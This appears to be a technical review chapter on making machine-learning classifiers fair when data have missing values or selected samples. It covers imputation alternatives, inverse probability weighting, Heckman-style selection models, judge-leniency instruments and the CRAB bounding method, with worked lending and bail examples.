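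Their alternative, *Fair MIP Forest*, uses decision trees, which can handle blanks directly. Each branch point compares a feature with a threshold, and training also determines whether people with a blank for that feature go left or right. For example, a tree might send incomes above $40,000 to the right and both lower incomes and blanks to the left. It can also split people by whether they answered.

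An optimiser chooses the features, thresholds, directions for blanks and final predictions together, to minimise

error + λ × (gap between groups).

The gap can be in accuracy, false positive rates, false negative rates or both error rates together, and a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Finding the best tree takes very long, so the algorithm trains 30 small trees on different batches of data, stops the search for each tree after 60 seconds, and combines their predictions by vote. This takes about 30 minutes in total, whereas earlier researchers reported over four hours for one fair tree.

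Jeong and colleagues compared the forest with three published fairness methods that used imputed data:

- On COMPAS, the forest was more accurate than the others at the same gap in false negative rates.
- On Adult, it did about as well as a method by Agarwal and colleagues with mean imputation.
- On a US survey of over 23,000 high-school students, it was more accurate at larger gaps, but Agarwal and colleagues' method achieved a smaller gap, close to 0.01.

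The researchers created the blanks in COMPAS and Adult themselves, in patterns that produced large gaps between groups. In COMPAS, for example, they deleted the number of prior convictions for 40% of Black defendants and 10% of white ones. The school survey has real blanks. The education of a student's second caregiver is missing for 51% of students from under-represented minorities and 36% of white and Asian students. The forest's mixed result on the survey is therefore probably a better guide to how well it would work in practice.

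### Using blanks as information

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) object to imputation in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* because it hides which values were missing. Suppose 20 of 100 people have Y = 1 and always leave a question blank, while the other 80 have Y = 0 and always answer it, half with "yes" and half with "no". A model that predicts Y = 1 for a blank and Y = 0 otherwise is right about everyone, so it satisfies equalized odds. If a developer replaces the blanks with "yes", 60 people have that answer and only 20 of them have Y = 1. The most accurate model then predicts Y = 0 for everyone and is right 80% of the time. Filling in "no" gives the same accuracy, and more data would not help.

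The loss is less extreme in the MNAR version of the income example. Low earners rarely report their incomes, so only 10 of the 290 casual workers with blanks have high incomes, and 61% of the 290 repay. Steady workers with blanks repay 71% of the time. Imputing income within job type and applying the correct repayment rates of 90% for high earners and 60% for low earners would predict 73% for casual workers and 88% for steady workers. A model that treats "blank" as a separate answer can learn the correct 61% and 71% from past repayments without using anyone's income, as long as future applicants leave blanks for the same reasons. In the MAR version, a blank doesn't help predict repayment once the model includes job type.

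Feng and colleagues propose three ways to keep this information in linear models, each of which works with existing fairness methods:

- Missingness indicators: enter zero in each blank and add the column's R as a feature. The score is then Σ w_j x_j(1 − R_j) + Σ b_j R_j, so each blank adds its own amount b_j.
- Adjustable weights: let the weight on one feature depend on which others are missing. Job type could then count for more when income is blank.
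- Clusters: divide people by which values they lack and train a separate fair model for each cluster, provided that each has enough people from every group.

For other types of model, they developed *FairMissBag*. It draws several random samples from the training data, keeping the number of people with each combination of A and Y the same. It then adds missingness indicators to each sample, imputes the missing values and trains a fair model on the result. The final prediction comes from a randomly chosen model or from the average of all the models' scores. If every model's equalized-odds gap is at most ε, choosing among them at random keeps the gap within ε.

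On COMPAS and a newer version of Adult with artificial blanks, the indicators and adjustable weights did about as well as imputation under MCAR and MAR, and clearly better under MNAR. But in the MNAR tests, the researchers made the blanks depend on the outcome, deleting prior convictions for 40% of people who reoffended and 10% of those who did not, so the blanks were bound to help with prediction.

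On the school survey, all three approaches beat imputation with one fairness method. With another, the indicators helped slightly, while the adjustable weights increased accuracy but also widened the gap between groups. In further tests, the indicators helped with three of four other fairness methods.

Feng and colleagues warn that people may hide unfavourable facts if a blank gives them a better score. The opposite problem arises if a blank lowers the score. In the lending graph, women who suspect wage discrimination withhold their incomes, so the indicator also carries information about sex. A model that marks down everyone with a blank income would penalise women more often than men, including women with high incomes.

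## Reweighting a selected sample

Imputation can fill in an applicant's missing values, but it can't help with applicants who are not in the file. Analysts usually make up for those missing applicants by giving extra weight to similar people in the file. Like the formula for adding outside figures, this relies on the recorded variables making the outcome independent of selection. The bank can use the weighted data set to train a model as well as to measure repayment rates.

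### Inverse probability weighting

*Inverse probability weighting* counts each person in the file 1/p times, where p is the chance that such a person gets into the file. If the chance is 20%, the population contains about five such people for each one in the file, so each one in the file counts five times.

Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, derive the weights from Bayes' rule, which gives the distribution in the file as

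P(x, a, y | S = 1) = P(S = 1 | x, a, y) P(x, a, y) / P(S = 1).

If selection depends only on the features and the sensitive attribute, then P(S = 1 | x, a, y) = P(S = 1 | x, a), and

P(x, a, y) = P(x, a, y | S = 1) × P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, a).

The left-hand side describes the target population, and the right-hand side describes the file with a weight on each person. P(S = 1) is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of any average or rate, leaving each person with a weight of 1/p.

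The method works under three conditions:

- The file records the causes of selection. It can do without a cause that has no connection with the outcome once the other variables are held fixed.
- Positivity holds, so every kind of person has some chance of selection. Otherwise the file may contain nobody of that kind to give extra weight to.
- The analyst can estimate p. The file alone doesn't show it, because everyone in the file has S = 1. The analyst needs external data or records of the people who were left out.

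### An example with two districts

Suppose a model approves 90% of qualified people in district 1 and 50% in district 2, regardless of group. Most of group b lives in district 2, but few of its members there get into the sample.

| Qualified people | Group a, district 1 | Group a, district 2 | Group b, district 1 | Group b, district 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the population | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
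| Approved by the model | 540 | 200 | 360 | 300 |
| Chance of selection | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| In the sample | 300 | 200 | 320 | 120 |
| In the sample and approved | 270 | 100 | 288 | 60 |
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 5 |

In the population, the true positive rate is 66% for group b and 74% for group a. In the sample, it is 348/440 = 79% for b and 370/500 = 74% for a, so the model seems to favour b. A developer who relied on the sample and wanted equal opportunity would make the model stricter with group b, which would hurt the group whose true positive rate is already lower.

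Weighting corrects the figure for group b:

(288 × 1.25 + 60 × 5) / (320 × 1.25 + 120 × 5) = 660 / 1,000 = 66%.

Group a's rate stays at 74% because all its members have the same weight. The weights have to account for district. If the analyst knew only that 44% of group b got into the sample, each member of group b would count 2.27 times and the group's rate would still be 79%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 120 people now stand for 600. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

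(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (320 × 1.25² + 120 × 5²) ≈ 286.

So the 440 sampled members of group b provide only as much information as about 286 would without weights, and the standard error of their true positive rate is about 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.3. If the chance of selection in district 2 were 2%, the sample would contain 332 members of group b, but they would provide only as much information as about 33.

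Analysts often cap large weights to avoid this. With a cap of 2, the weighted rate for group b would be 480/640 = 75%. That estimate is more stable, but it puts group b ahead of group a again.

### Where the weights come from

Kallus and Zhou distinguish two situations. If the bank keeps every application, it can train a classifier to predict which ones it approved and use the predicted probability of approval as p. If it has only the approved cases, it needs external data on the features of the target population. It then weights each kind of person by their share of the target population divided by their share of the approved cases.

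They also prove that measuring a group's error rates only requires weights that are correct up to a constant factor within that group. Weights of 1 and 4 for group b also give 66%. The analyst therefore has to know how each group divides between the districts, but not what fraction of the group is in the sample. The factor matters when training one model on both groups, because it determines how much each group counts.

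Kallus and Zhou's study of New York's stop-and-frisk records is in the second situation, because police keep no record of pedestrians they don't stop. They divided each precinct-and-race group's share of the city's residents, taken from census survey data, by its share of the stops, and capped the ratio at 10. These weights gave the unequal citywide rates reported earlier, from 11% of innocent white people to 20% of white Hispanics.

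A stricter adjustment, for equalized odds, did not solve the problem. Among people police had stopped, the adjusted model targeted 14% of innocent people in every group. When the sample was weighted to represent residents, it targeted 15% of innocent white people, 17% of Black people, 19% of Black Hispanics and 22% of white Hispanics. Residents are also an imperfect target population, since many people police stop in a business district live elsewhere.

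The remedy is to adjust the model using weighted error rates. Hardt and colleagues' method sets a separate cut-off score for each group so that the groups' error rates match, and it works the same way with weighted rates. In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan data, weighting lowered the cut-offs that had been too strict for the disadvantaged group.

Keeping refused applications does not guarantee good weights. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from the US lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. The rejected file has each applicant's credit score, while the issued file has only the midpoint of a range of scores. The rejected file also lists the loan amount the applicant requested, while the issued file sometimes lists a reduced amount. A classifier could separate the two files using these differences alone. It would then estimate approved applicants'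 chance of approval at close to 100%, and the weights would correct almost none of the selection bias.

Weighting is also not always the most accurate way to use external data. Hafer and Marx report that in 2023 tests by Boeken and colleagues, the method with two regressions clearly outperformed weighting. It also beat a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a regression with weights so that only one of the two has to be right. But those tests measured average outcomes, and a developer training a fair classifier may still need weights.

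### Fair classifiers from weighted data

Du and Wu use the weights both in training and in the fairness constraint. When the selection probabilities are known, their classifier minimises

(1/n) Σ w_i × loss_i, with w_i = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x_i, a_i),

while keeping the weighted gap in approval rates below a chosen limit. A group's weighted approval rate is the total weight of its approved members divided by the total weight of all its members. With correct weights and enough data, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity on the weighted file also satisfies it in the target population. Approval rates change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise, so the algorithm actually limits the weighted covariance between A and each person's distance from the decision boundary.

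In practice the probabilities are estimates. Du and Wu's robust version assumes that each true probability is within ε of its estimate. If the estimate for district 2 is 20% and ε is 5 percentage points, the weight could be anywhere from 4 to 6.7. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the classifier fixed and find the probabilities within the range that make its weighted loss as large as possible.
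2. Hold those probabilities fixed and retrain the classifier to reduce the loss and the fairness penalty.

Du and Wu propose one algorithm for developers with unlabelled data from the target population and another for those without. The first estimates p for each combination of features by dividing its count in the training data by its count in the target data. It takes ε from a known error bound that shrinks as the target data grow. The second sorts the training data into clusters, assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same chance of selection, and lets the clusters' weights vary within a set distance of 1. The data don't show whether that distance is large enough.

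To test the algorithms, Du and Wu drew biased training samples from the Adult dataset and a Dutch census. They kept 70% of people with at least ten years of education and 30% of the others in Adult, and they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people in the Dutch data. The gap is the difference in favourable predictions between men and women.

| | Adult: test accuracy | Adult: training gap | Adult: test gap | Dutch: test accuracy | Dutch: training gap | Dutch: test gap |
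|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.788 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.682 | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Constraint, no weights | 0.762 | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.662 | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Robust weights in the loss only | 0.788 | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.688 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| Robust weights in the loss and constraint | 0.782 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| The same, without target data | 0.768 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.676 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

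When Du and Wu weighted only the loss, accuracy improved but the fairness gaps on the test data remained large. The gap fell below their limit of 0.05 only when they weighted the fairness constraint as well.

The robust version protects mainly accuracy, rather than fairness, against wrong probabilities. In its first step, the algorithm can choose only probabilities under which the classifier satisfies the fairness constraint, so it never searches for the ones that would make the classifier most unfair. It therefore does not quite guarantee fairness for every set of probabilities within the range, as Du and Wu write that it does.

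The test conditions were also favourable, because selection depended on a single recorded feature. Du and Wu leave outcome-dependent selection and the equal opportunity measure to future work. They use demographic parity, which, unlike equal opportunity, a developer with unlabelled target data can check without weights.

### Avoiding extreme weights

With many features, some kinds of people are so rare in the sample that their weights become enormous. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues point out in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) that weights can become enormous even when the sample and the population are similar. For example, if a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both but a slightly different average, the weights grow without limit towards one end of the curve.

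Their method needs labelled data from the file and unlabelled data from the target population. It assumes that P(Y | X, A) is the same in both, which researchers call *covariate shift*. Training is a game between the predictor and an imaginary opponent that assigns outcomes to people in the target population to make the predictions as bad as possible. The assigned outcomes have to match averages in the file, such as the average income of people who repaid, and an estimate of how many people in each group would repay.

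The predictor minimises its loss plus μ times the gap in true positive rates. It computes the gap from the opponent's outcomes, because there are no real ones, and a search finds the μ that brings this gap to zero. Without the fairness term, the predictor has the form

P(y | x) ∝ exp[ (P_file(x) / P_target(x)) × θ·φ(x, y) ],

where φ describes the person's features and the possible outcome, and θ contains the learned coefficients. The ratio is the inverse of the usual weight. For people who are rare in the file, it is small, and the prediction moves towards 50%. For example, a predicted repayment chance of 90% at a ratio of 1 becomes 63% at a ratio of 0.25 if θ stays the same. The model becomes less confident about such people, whereas weighting would have made it rely more heavily on the few it had seen.

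Rezaei and colleagues drew biased samples from COMPAS, German credit, and data sets on drug use and heart arrhythmia, with three strengths of bias for each. Their method had the smallest gap in equal opportunity in 10 of the 12 cases. In four of those, it was also at least as accurate as the best competing method. On COMPAS, two simpler methods did nearly as well, and one of them had no fairness term.

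The method still depends on the ratio P_file / P_target, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. Rezaei and colleagues first reduced the features to two dimensions. On the drug data, the results were very sensitive to the estimate when the bias was weaker. They also had no target outcomes for tuning the model, so they had to choose one of its settings as if the two populations were the same.

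### When approval depended on unrecorded facts

Both methods assume that recorded features account for selection. Under selective labels, this means that officers used only information in the file. If that is true and everyone had some chance of approval, weighting can correct one model's figures and can also be used to estimate the whole *fairness-accuracy frontier*, as Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) do in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A model is on the frontier if no other model would improve accuracy for one group, or narrow the gap between groups, without doing worse on another of these measures. The frontier is relevant to US employment law, under which a selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer as well with less discriminatory impact.

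The assumption fails in the earlier example of family help, where 82% of approved applicants repay but the true rate is 70%. Because nobody recorded family help, the analyst sees only that half the applicants got a loan and counts each approved person twice, so the weighted repayment rate is still 82%. The correct weights are 1.25 for people with help and 5 for people without, but the analyst can't tell who had help.

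Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, found the same problem in a test with 10,459 home loan applications whose outcomes were all known. They simulated ten officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, and deleted the outcomes of the applicants these officers refused. Classifiers trained with weights based on recorded features were about as accurate as those trained with no correction.

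Applicants can also act on unrecorded facts. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer. Among funded loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes. This gap could disappear among all applicants only if some kinds of unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features.

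### Selection models

Economists have tried to correct for unrecorded facts since the 1970s. The best-known method is James Heckman's from 1979, which Hafer and Marx count among the fundamental achievements of research on missing data. It has one equation for selection and one for a numerical outcome, such as the bank's profit on a loan:

- S = 1 if γ·W + u > 0
- Y = β·X + e

W and X are recorded features, u is everything unrecorded that affects approval, and e is everything unrecorded that affects profit. The model assumes that u and e are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If officers rely on real but unrecorded signs of reliability, ρ is positive.

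The correction takes three steps:

1. Use all applications, approved or not, to estimate each applicant's chance of approval.
2. For each approved person, calculate λ, the average value of u among approved people with that chance. For an applicant with a 90% chance it is 0.19, since nearly all such applicants get a loan. For one with a 20% chance it is 1.40, because only an unusually good impression could have tipped the decision.
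3. Regress profit on X and λ among approved people. The coefficient of λ estimates ρσ, where σ is the standard deviation of e. Leave the λ term out when predicting for all applicants.

If ρ is 0.5 and σ is $1,000, approved applicants who had a 20% chance of approval bring in $700 more on average than all applicants like them would. For those who had a 90% chance, the difference is about $100. So the correction is largest for the kinds of people the bank usually refused. If the bank approved one group less often, a model without the correction would be too optimistic about that group's other applicants.

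Step 3 is the weak point. If W and X contain the same features, λ is a nonlinear function of those features, so the regression can separate its effect from theirs only by relying on the exact shape of the normal distribution. The method is much more reliable if W includes something that affects approval but not profit, such as how busy the branch was that day.

Lenders call such corrections *reject inference*. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduces a 2013 analysis of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. The 2013 analysis used a method that allows approval to depend on the outcome itself. The new paper concludes that the data do not determine the dependence that the method is supposed to correct for. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when lenders repeatedly retrain their models with reject inference,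 accuracy can rise while recall, the share of true cases that the model detects, collapses.

### Lenient and strict decision makers

Differences between officers can supply what the selection model lacks. If the bank assigns applications to officers at random, each officer sees the same mix of people, including the same share with family help. Suppose three officers have these records:

| | Strict officer | Middle officer | Lenient officer |
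|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Loans repaid per 100 applications | 56.4 | 64.4 | 72.0 |

The repayment rate falls by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the approval rate. If this trend continued, an officer who approved everybody would see a repayment rate of 86%, which would be the rate for all applicants. Economists call this approach *identification at infinity*. It doesn't require a record of what the officers knew, but some officers must be very lenient, because the estimate becomes less reliable the further the trend is extrapolated.

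Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply this to bail in New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. Courts learn whether a defendant would commit pretrial misconduct only if a judge releases that person. Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from judges with high release rates to estimate the misconduct rate among all defendants and how misconduct correlates with race and with each input to a risk score.

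They then ask whether Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct get the same scores. In a linear model, the average difference in scores is Σ Γ_k β_k, where Γ_k is the average gap in input k between these two groups and β_k is the model's coefficient for that input. If Black defendants have on average 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and each conviction adds three points to the score, this input adds 1.5 points to the difference in scores. Arnold and colleagues subtract Γ_k from each input for Black defendants before training.

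A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new model removed this difference and reduced mean squared error by 12.1%, because it corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Subtracting the gaps is a separate step from correcting for selection, as it also deals with unequal policing in the past. Arnold and colleagues warn that using race explicitly could expose the model to legal challenge.

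Chen and colleagues show how much these methods depend on further assumptions. They treat the officer as an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether an outcome is observed but has no other connection with it. If Z is the officer's number, they prove that

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(S·Y, Z | x) / Cov(S, Z | x)

under an extra condition. One way to meet it is for all officers to respond to unrecorded facts in the same way and differ only in how many people they approve at each level of those facts. In the example, the lenient officer approves 20 more people per 100 than the strict one, and 15.6 more repay, so the formula gives 78%. That is the repayment rate among the extra people, and it is too low if officers refuse the riskiest applicants first.

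So the same records give 86% under one assumption and 78% under another. Without either assumption, the lenient officer's figures show only that the rate is between 72% (if none of the 20 refused applicants would have repaid) and 92% (if all of them would have).

In their simulation, Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a classifier to do well in the worst case within such a range. Its advantage over uncorrected classifiers grew as the hidden variable became more important. It did better than the exact formula even when the extra condition was true, perhaps because a ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the method makes decisions fairer. If officers handle different neighbourhoods or types of loan, assignment is random only among applicants who match on neighbourhood or loan type.

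### Approving some people at random

A bank that can still change its policy can solve this more directly by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It then knows those applicants' chance of approval exactly, and that chance does not depend on anything loan officers noticed.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 applicants like those in the family-help example. Officers approve 5,000, of whom 4,100 repay. The bank also lends to a random 5% of the 5,000 it would have refused. Of these 250 people, 145 repay. Each of the 250 counts 20 times, so the estimated number of applicants who would repay is 4,100 + 145 × 20 = 7,000. That gives the true rate of 70%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The random loans lead to 105 defaults, compared with about 45 among 250 people whom the officers approved.

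Valdrighi and colleagues build this kind of exploration into an algorithm called SELLF, which makes lending decisions repeatedly and learns from the results. It predicts the outcomes of people it refuses and uses the predictions to estimate unfairness. These estimates can mislead even if the predictions are equally good for both groups. When the bank compares the groups' repayment rates, the estimated gap equals the true gap plus

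r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average error in its refused members' predictions. If the predictions are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, but the bank refuses 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the estimated gap is off by four points.

SELLF keeps this error small in two ways. When training the predictor, it weights each person by the inverse of the probability that at least one of its past policies would have approved them. If three policies each had a 20% chance of approving someone, the combined chance is 49%, so the weight is about 2 instead of 5. SELLF also adds a penalty when the people it accepts and refuses become too different, which leads it to approve some riskier applicants.

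The table shows results from simulated lending, where each method started with funds of 1,000.

| | Gap in true positive rates | Funds, averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods using accepted people only | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an approval chance below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 |

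The three methods that measured fairness among accepted people were about as unfair as the one that ignored fairness. SELLF nearly closed the gap but lost about 60% of the profit. In a simulation of school admissions, where decisions had less influence on who was qualified, SELLF reduced the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12.

Random approval is harder to justify outside a simulation. A borrower who defaults may be worse off than if the bank had refused the loan, and a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that using a policy for learning may be infeasible where the consequences are serious, and suggest adapting their method to historical records.

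## Bounding unfairness when the sample cannot be fully corrected

To weight a sample, the bank needs to know how likely each kind of person was to be included, and often it can't find out. It may know that selection depended on district and on having an online account, but have outside figures only for district, or none at all. Even then, it can work out how unfair its model could be in the worst case.

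Zhu, Sabri and colleagues call this method *consistent range approximation* and implemented it in a system named CRAB. The idea comes from database research on tables with errors, where a query returns the range of answers across the possible repairs of the table. In CRAB, a repair is a complete data set that contains the sample, adds the missing people, and agrees with the causal graph and any external data. There can be infinitely many repairs, so CRAB uses formulas to find the model's largest unfairness across them. If that is 0.05, the model's unfairness in the target population is at most 0.05.

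Zhu and colleagues measure unfairness as the average, over the values k of the admissible features K, of

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, k) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, k),

where A = 1 is the group the model favours. With no admissible features, this is the gap in demographic parity. If K is the outcome and only people with Y = 1 count, it is the gap in true positive rates.

### The bound without external data

The analyst first needs a set of recorded variables C that, together with A and K, makes the features independent of selection. The direct causes of S always work, if the file records them all. Then the earlier formula for adding external data gives, for each group,

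P(Ŷ = 1 | a, k) = Σ_c P(Ŷ = 1 | a, k, c, S = 1) P(c | a, k).

The first factor comes from the sample. The second is unknown, but it is a set of shares that add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average and can't be above its largest term or below its smallest. The gap is therefore at most

max_c P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, k, c, S = 1) − min_c P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, k, c, S = 1),

averaged over k.

In the two-district sample from the previous section, the model approves 90% of qualified people in district 1 and 50% in district 2, whatever their group. The gap in true positive rates between the groups is therefore at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It would come close to 0.4 if nearly all of group a's qualified people lived in district 1 and nearly all of group b's in district 2. The sample doesn't establish which group the model favours, so the analyst also has to calculate the bound with the groups swapped. It is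 again 0.4, so either group could be ahead by up to 40 percentage points.

Knowing the total number of qualified people in each group would narrow the bounds a lot, though CRAB's formula doesn't use such totals. The sample shows the districts of 500 qualified people in group a (300 in district 1 and 200 in district 2) and 440 in group b (320 and 120). If the analyst also knows that each group has 1,000 qualified people, the districts of only 500 people in group a and 560 in group b are unknown. Group a's true positive rate is then between 62% and 82% and group b's between 63% and 85%, so group a's rate can be higher by at most 19 percentage points and group b's by at most 23.

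### Exact answers and bounds in between

If an outside source gives P(c | a, k), the analyst can put it into the sum and get the gap exactly. Among qualified people, 60% of group a and 40% of group b live in district 1:

- Group a: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74
- Group b: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66

The gap is 0.08 in favour of group a, the same as in the full population.

A census doesn't record who is qualified, so it can't supply these shares directly. Zhu and colleagues show how to get them when selection does not depend directly on K. Suppose the census counts 500 members of group b in district 1 and 1,000 in district 2, and 80% and 60% of those in the sample are qualified. Applying these rates to the census counts gives 400 and 600 qualified people, so district 1 has 40% of the group's qualified members and district 2 has 60%.

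If selection depends on Y, the analyst can sometimes replace Y in C with other variables. In the policing example, the police might record people based partly on drug use and partly on ZIP code. No outside source lists drug users, but conditioning on ZIP code, income, education and work also makes the features independent of selection, and a census may cover those variables.

Often the outside source covers only some of the variables in C. Call these C₁ and the rest C₂. The analyst can use the known shares of C₁ and assume the worst about C₂:

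Σ_c₁ [ P(c₁ | A = 1, k) max_c₂ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, k, c₁, c₂, S = 1) − P(c₁ | A = 0, k) min_c₂ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, k, c₁, c₂, S = 1) ].

Zhu and colleagues mistakenly print a maximum in the second term of this formula as well, but their proof uses a minimum there. The proof also replaces the joint share of c₁ and c₂ with the larger share of c₁ in both terms, which isn't valid for the subtracted term. The formula above is still right, because within each value of c₁ the group's approval rate is an average over c₂ and so can't be below the minimum.

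The misprint matters in practice. Suppose selection also depended on whether people had an online account, and the model approves these shares of qualified people in both groups:

| | With an account | Without an account |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 95% | 85% |
| District 2 | 55% | 45% |

The analyst knows the district shares but not who has an account. Group a's rate is at most 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, and group b's is at least 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.61, so the gap is at most 0.18. Using the misprinted maximum for group b would give 0.71 and a supposed bound of 0.08, which the true gap would exceed if, for example, everyone in group a had an account and nobody in group b did. Without the district shares, the bound would be 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

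### Training with the bound as a penalty

CRAB also uses the bound to train models. It minimises

loss + λ × max(bound, τ),

where τ is the unfairness the developer will accept and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the selected sample.
2. Compute the bound for the current model, using whichever formula the external data allow.
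3. Add the penalty and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total.

Once the bound falls below τ, reducing it further brings no benefit. Training uses predicted probabilities instead of decisions, so a developer should recompute the bound from the model's final yes-or-no decisions. Training may also end with a bound above τ, because the penalty only discourages a large bound.

Without external data, a bound of zero in both directions requires the model to approve qualified people at the same rate in every district and in both groups, because any difference between districts could produce a difference between groups. A lender would have to give up much of the information district provides about repayment. If the lender has the district shares, only the groups' overall rates have to match.

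The loss still comes from the unweighted sample. CRAB limits unfairness in the target population, but it doesn't correct the model's accuracy for selection.

### Experiments on Adult, Law and HMDA

Zhu and colleagues tested CRAB on three real data sets:

- Adult: 45,000 people, with income as the outcome and gender as the sensitive attribute.
- Law: 18,000 law students, with passing an exam as the outcome and race as the sensitive attribute.
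- HMDA: 3.2 million US mortgage applications, with approval as the outcome and race as the sensitive attribute.

They created the selection bias themselves by making each person's chance of inclusion depend on chosen variables. They removed people from the training and validation data but left the test data complete, and repeated each experiment five times.

The first tests compared CRAB, without external data, to four published fairness methods that assume the training data are representative. Selection depended on the sensitive attribute and one other feature. With τ = 0, CRAB's gap in true positive rates was below 0.05 on every data set, while most of the other methods left substantial gaps. Those methods did worst when selection had made the training data look much fairer than the test data, because the training data then showed little unfairness to detect.

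Tightening τ from 0.1 to 0 lowered the F1 score by around 8% on Adult and by less than 1% on the other data sets. F1 here combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of favourable outcomes that the model correctly predicts.

The next tests compared CRAB, given varying amounts of external data, with an inverse probability weighting method by Cortes and colleagues and a method by Rezaei and colleagues. Every version of CRAB brought the gap close to zero. Weighting worked in several cases but left large gaps when selection also depended on the outcome, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to noisy estimates of the selection probabilities. Rezaei and colleagues' method also often left gaps, and it did not finish on HMDA within 100 hours, while CRAB took under nine minutes.

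External data also reduced the loss in predictive performance that came with enforcing fairness. On Adult, CRAB reached a demographic parity gap of zero with an F1 score of 0.52 without external data and 0.59 with partial external data. But a loose bound can make training stricter than necessary, which made the version with partial external data less accurate in one of the HMDA tests.

The most realistic test used mortgage applications from two Louisiana parishes, Calcasieu and Orleans, with public census figures as the external data. The census did not exactly match the mix of applicants, but models trained with CRAB still came close to demographic parity. In Calcasieu, the CRAB model had an even higher F1 score than an ordinary model trained on the selected data. The selection was still artificial, because Zhu and colleagues had removed people by age and race.

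### What can break the guarantee

CRAB's mathematical guarantee holds if the graph is right, every relevant kind of person appears in the sample, the external figures describe the target population, and the sample is so large that its rates contain no chance error. In the experiments, the gaps were small on test data when CRAB was given the true causes of selection, but these results don't show what happens when an analyst gets the causes wrong.

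Suppose that selection in district 2 also depended on the length of people's credit history, but the causal graph leaves this out. The model approves half of the 120 qualified members of group b in the sample, but only 30% of the 480 outside it, who have shorter histories. Group b's true positive rate is then 56%, and the gap is about 0.18 instead of the supposedly exact 0.08. The bound of 0.4 happens to hold in this case because it was loose.

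A subgroup that never appears in the sample causes a different problem. Suppose 10% of group b's qualified people live in a third district that is missing from the file, and the other 90% have a true positive rate of 66%. The group's overall rate could be anywhere from 59% to 69%, so the gap is between 0.05 and 0.15. If the analyst doesn't know how many people live there, the gap could be as large as 0.9. CRAB's formula would still give 0.4, because it takes the minimum only over districts in the sample.

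Small samples make the rates unreliable. With 120 people, the standard error of the 50% approval rate in district 2 is about 4.6 percentage points, and with 12 people it would be 14. The more variables C contains, the fewer people share each combination of values. Chance then tends to make the maximum too high and the minimum too low, so the bound is usually too wide, but it can also be too narrow. Training makes a bound that is too narrow more likely, because it lowers the bound on the training rows partly by fitting their chance variation. It is safer to recompute the bound on selected data that the model hasn't seen and to add a margin for sampling error.

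Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, measured how often a similar bound fails in finite data. Theirs limits a model's average loss in the target population, not its unfairness. They assume that the analyst has full outside figures on some causes of selection and only means and variances for the other variables. Each person's loss counts w × φ times:

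- w is the share of people with the same known causes in the target population, divided by their share in the sample.
- φ covers the remaining causes. If people with certain features and a certain outcome make up 6% of the sample in a district, but 10% of those with private insurance there, φ is 10/6, as if everyone in the district had private insurance.

To find the remaining causes, their algorithm looks for selection weights that make the sample's averages match the population's, and keeps the variables that clearly contribute to those weights.

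They simulated selection on health records from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. The bound held in 97% of tests, allowing for a tiny shortfall, compared with 82% for the best competing estimate. In fully synthetic data, it held in 90% of tests. The bound was most likely to be too low when samples were small or selection was strong, because some kinds of people were then missing from the sample.

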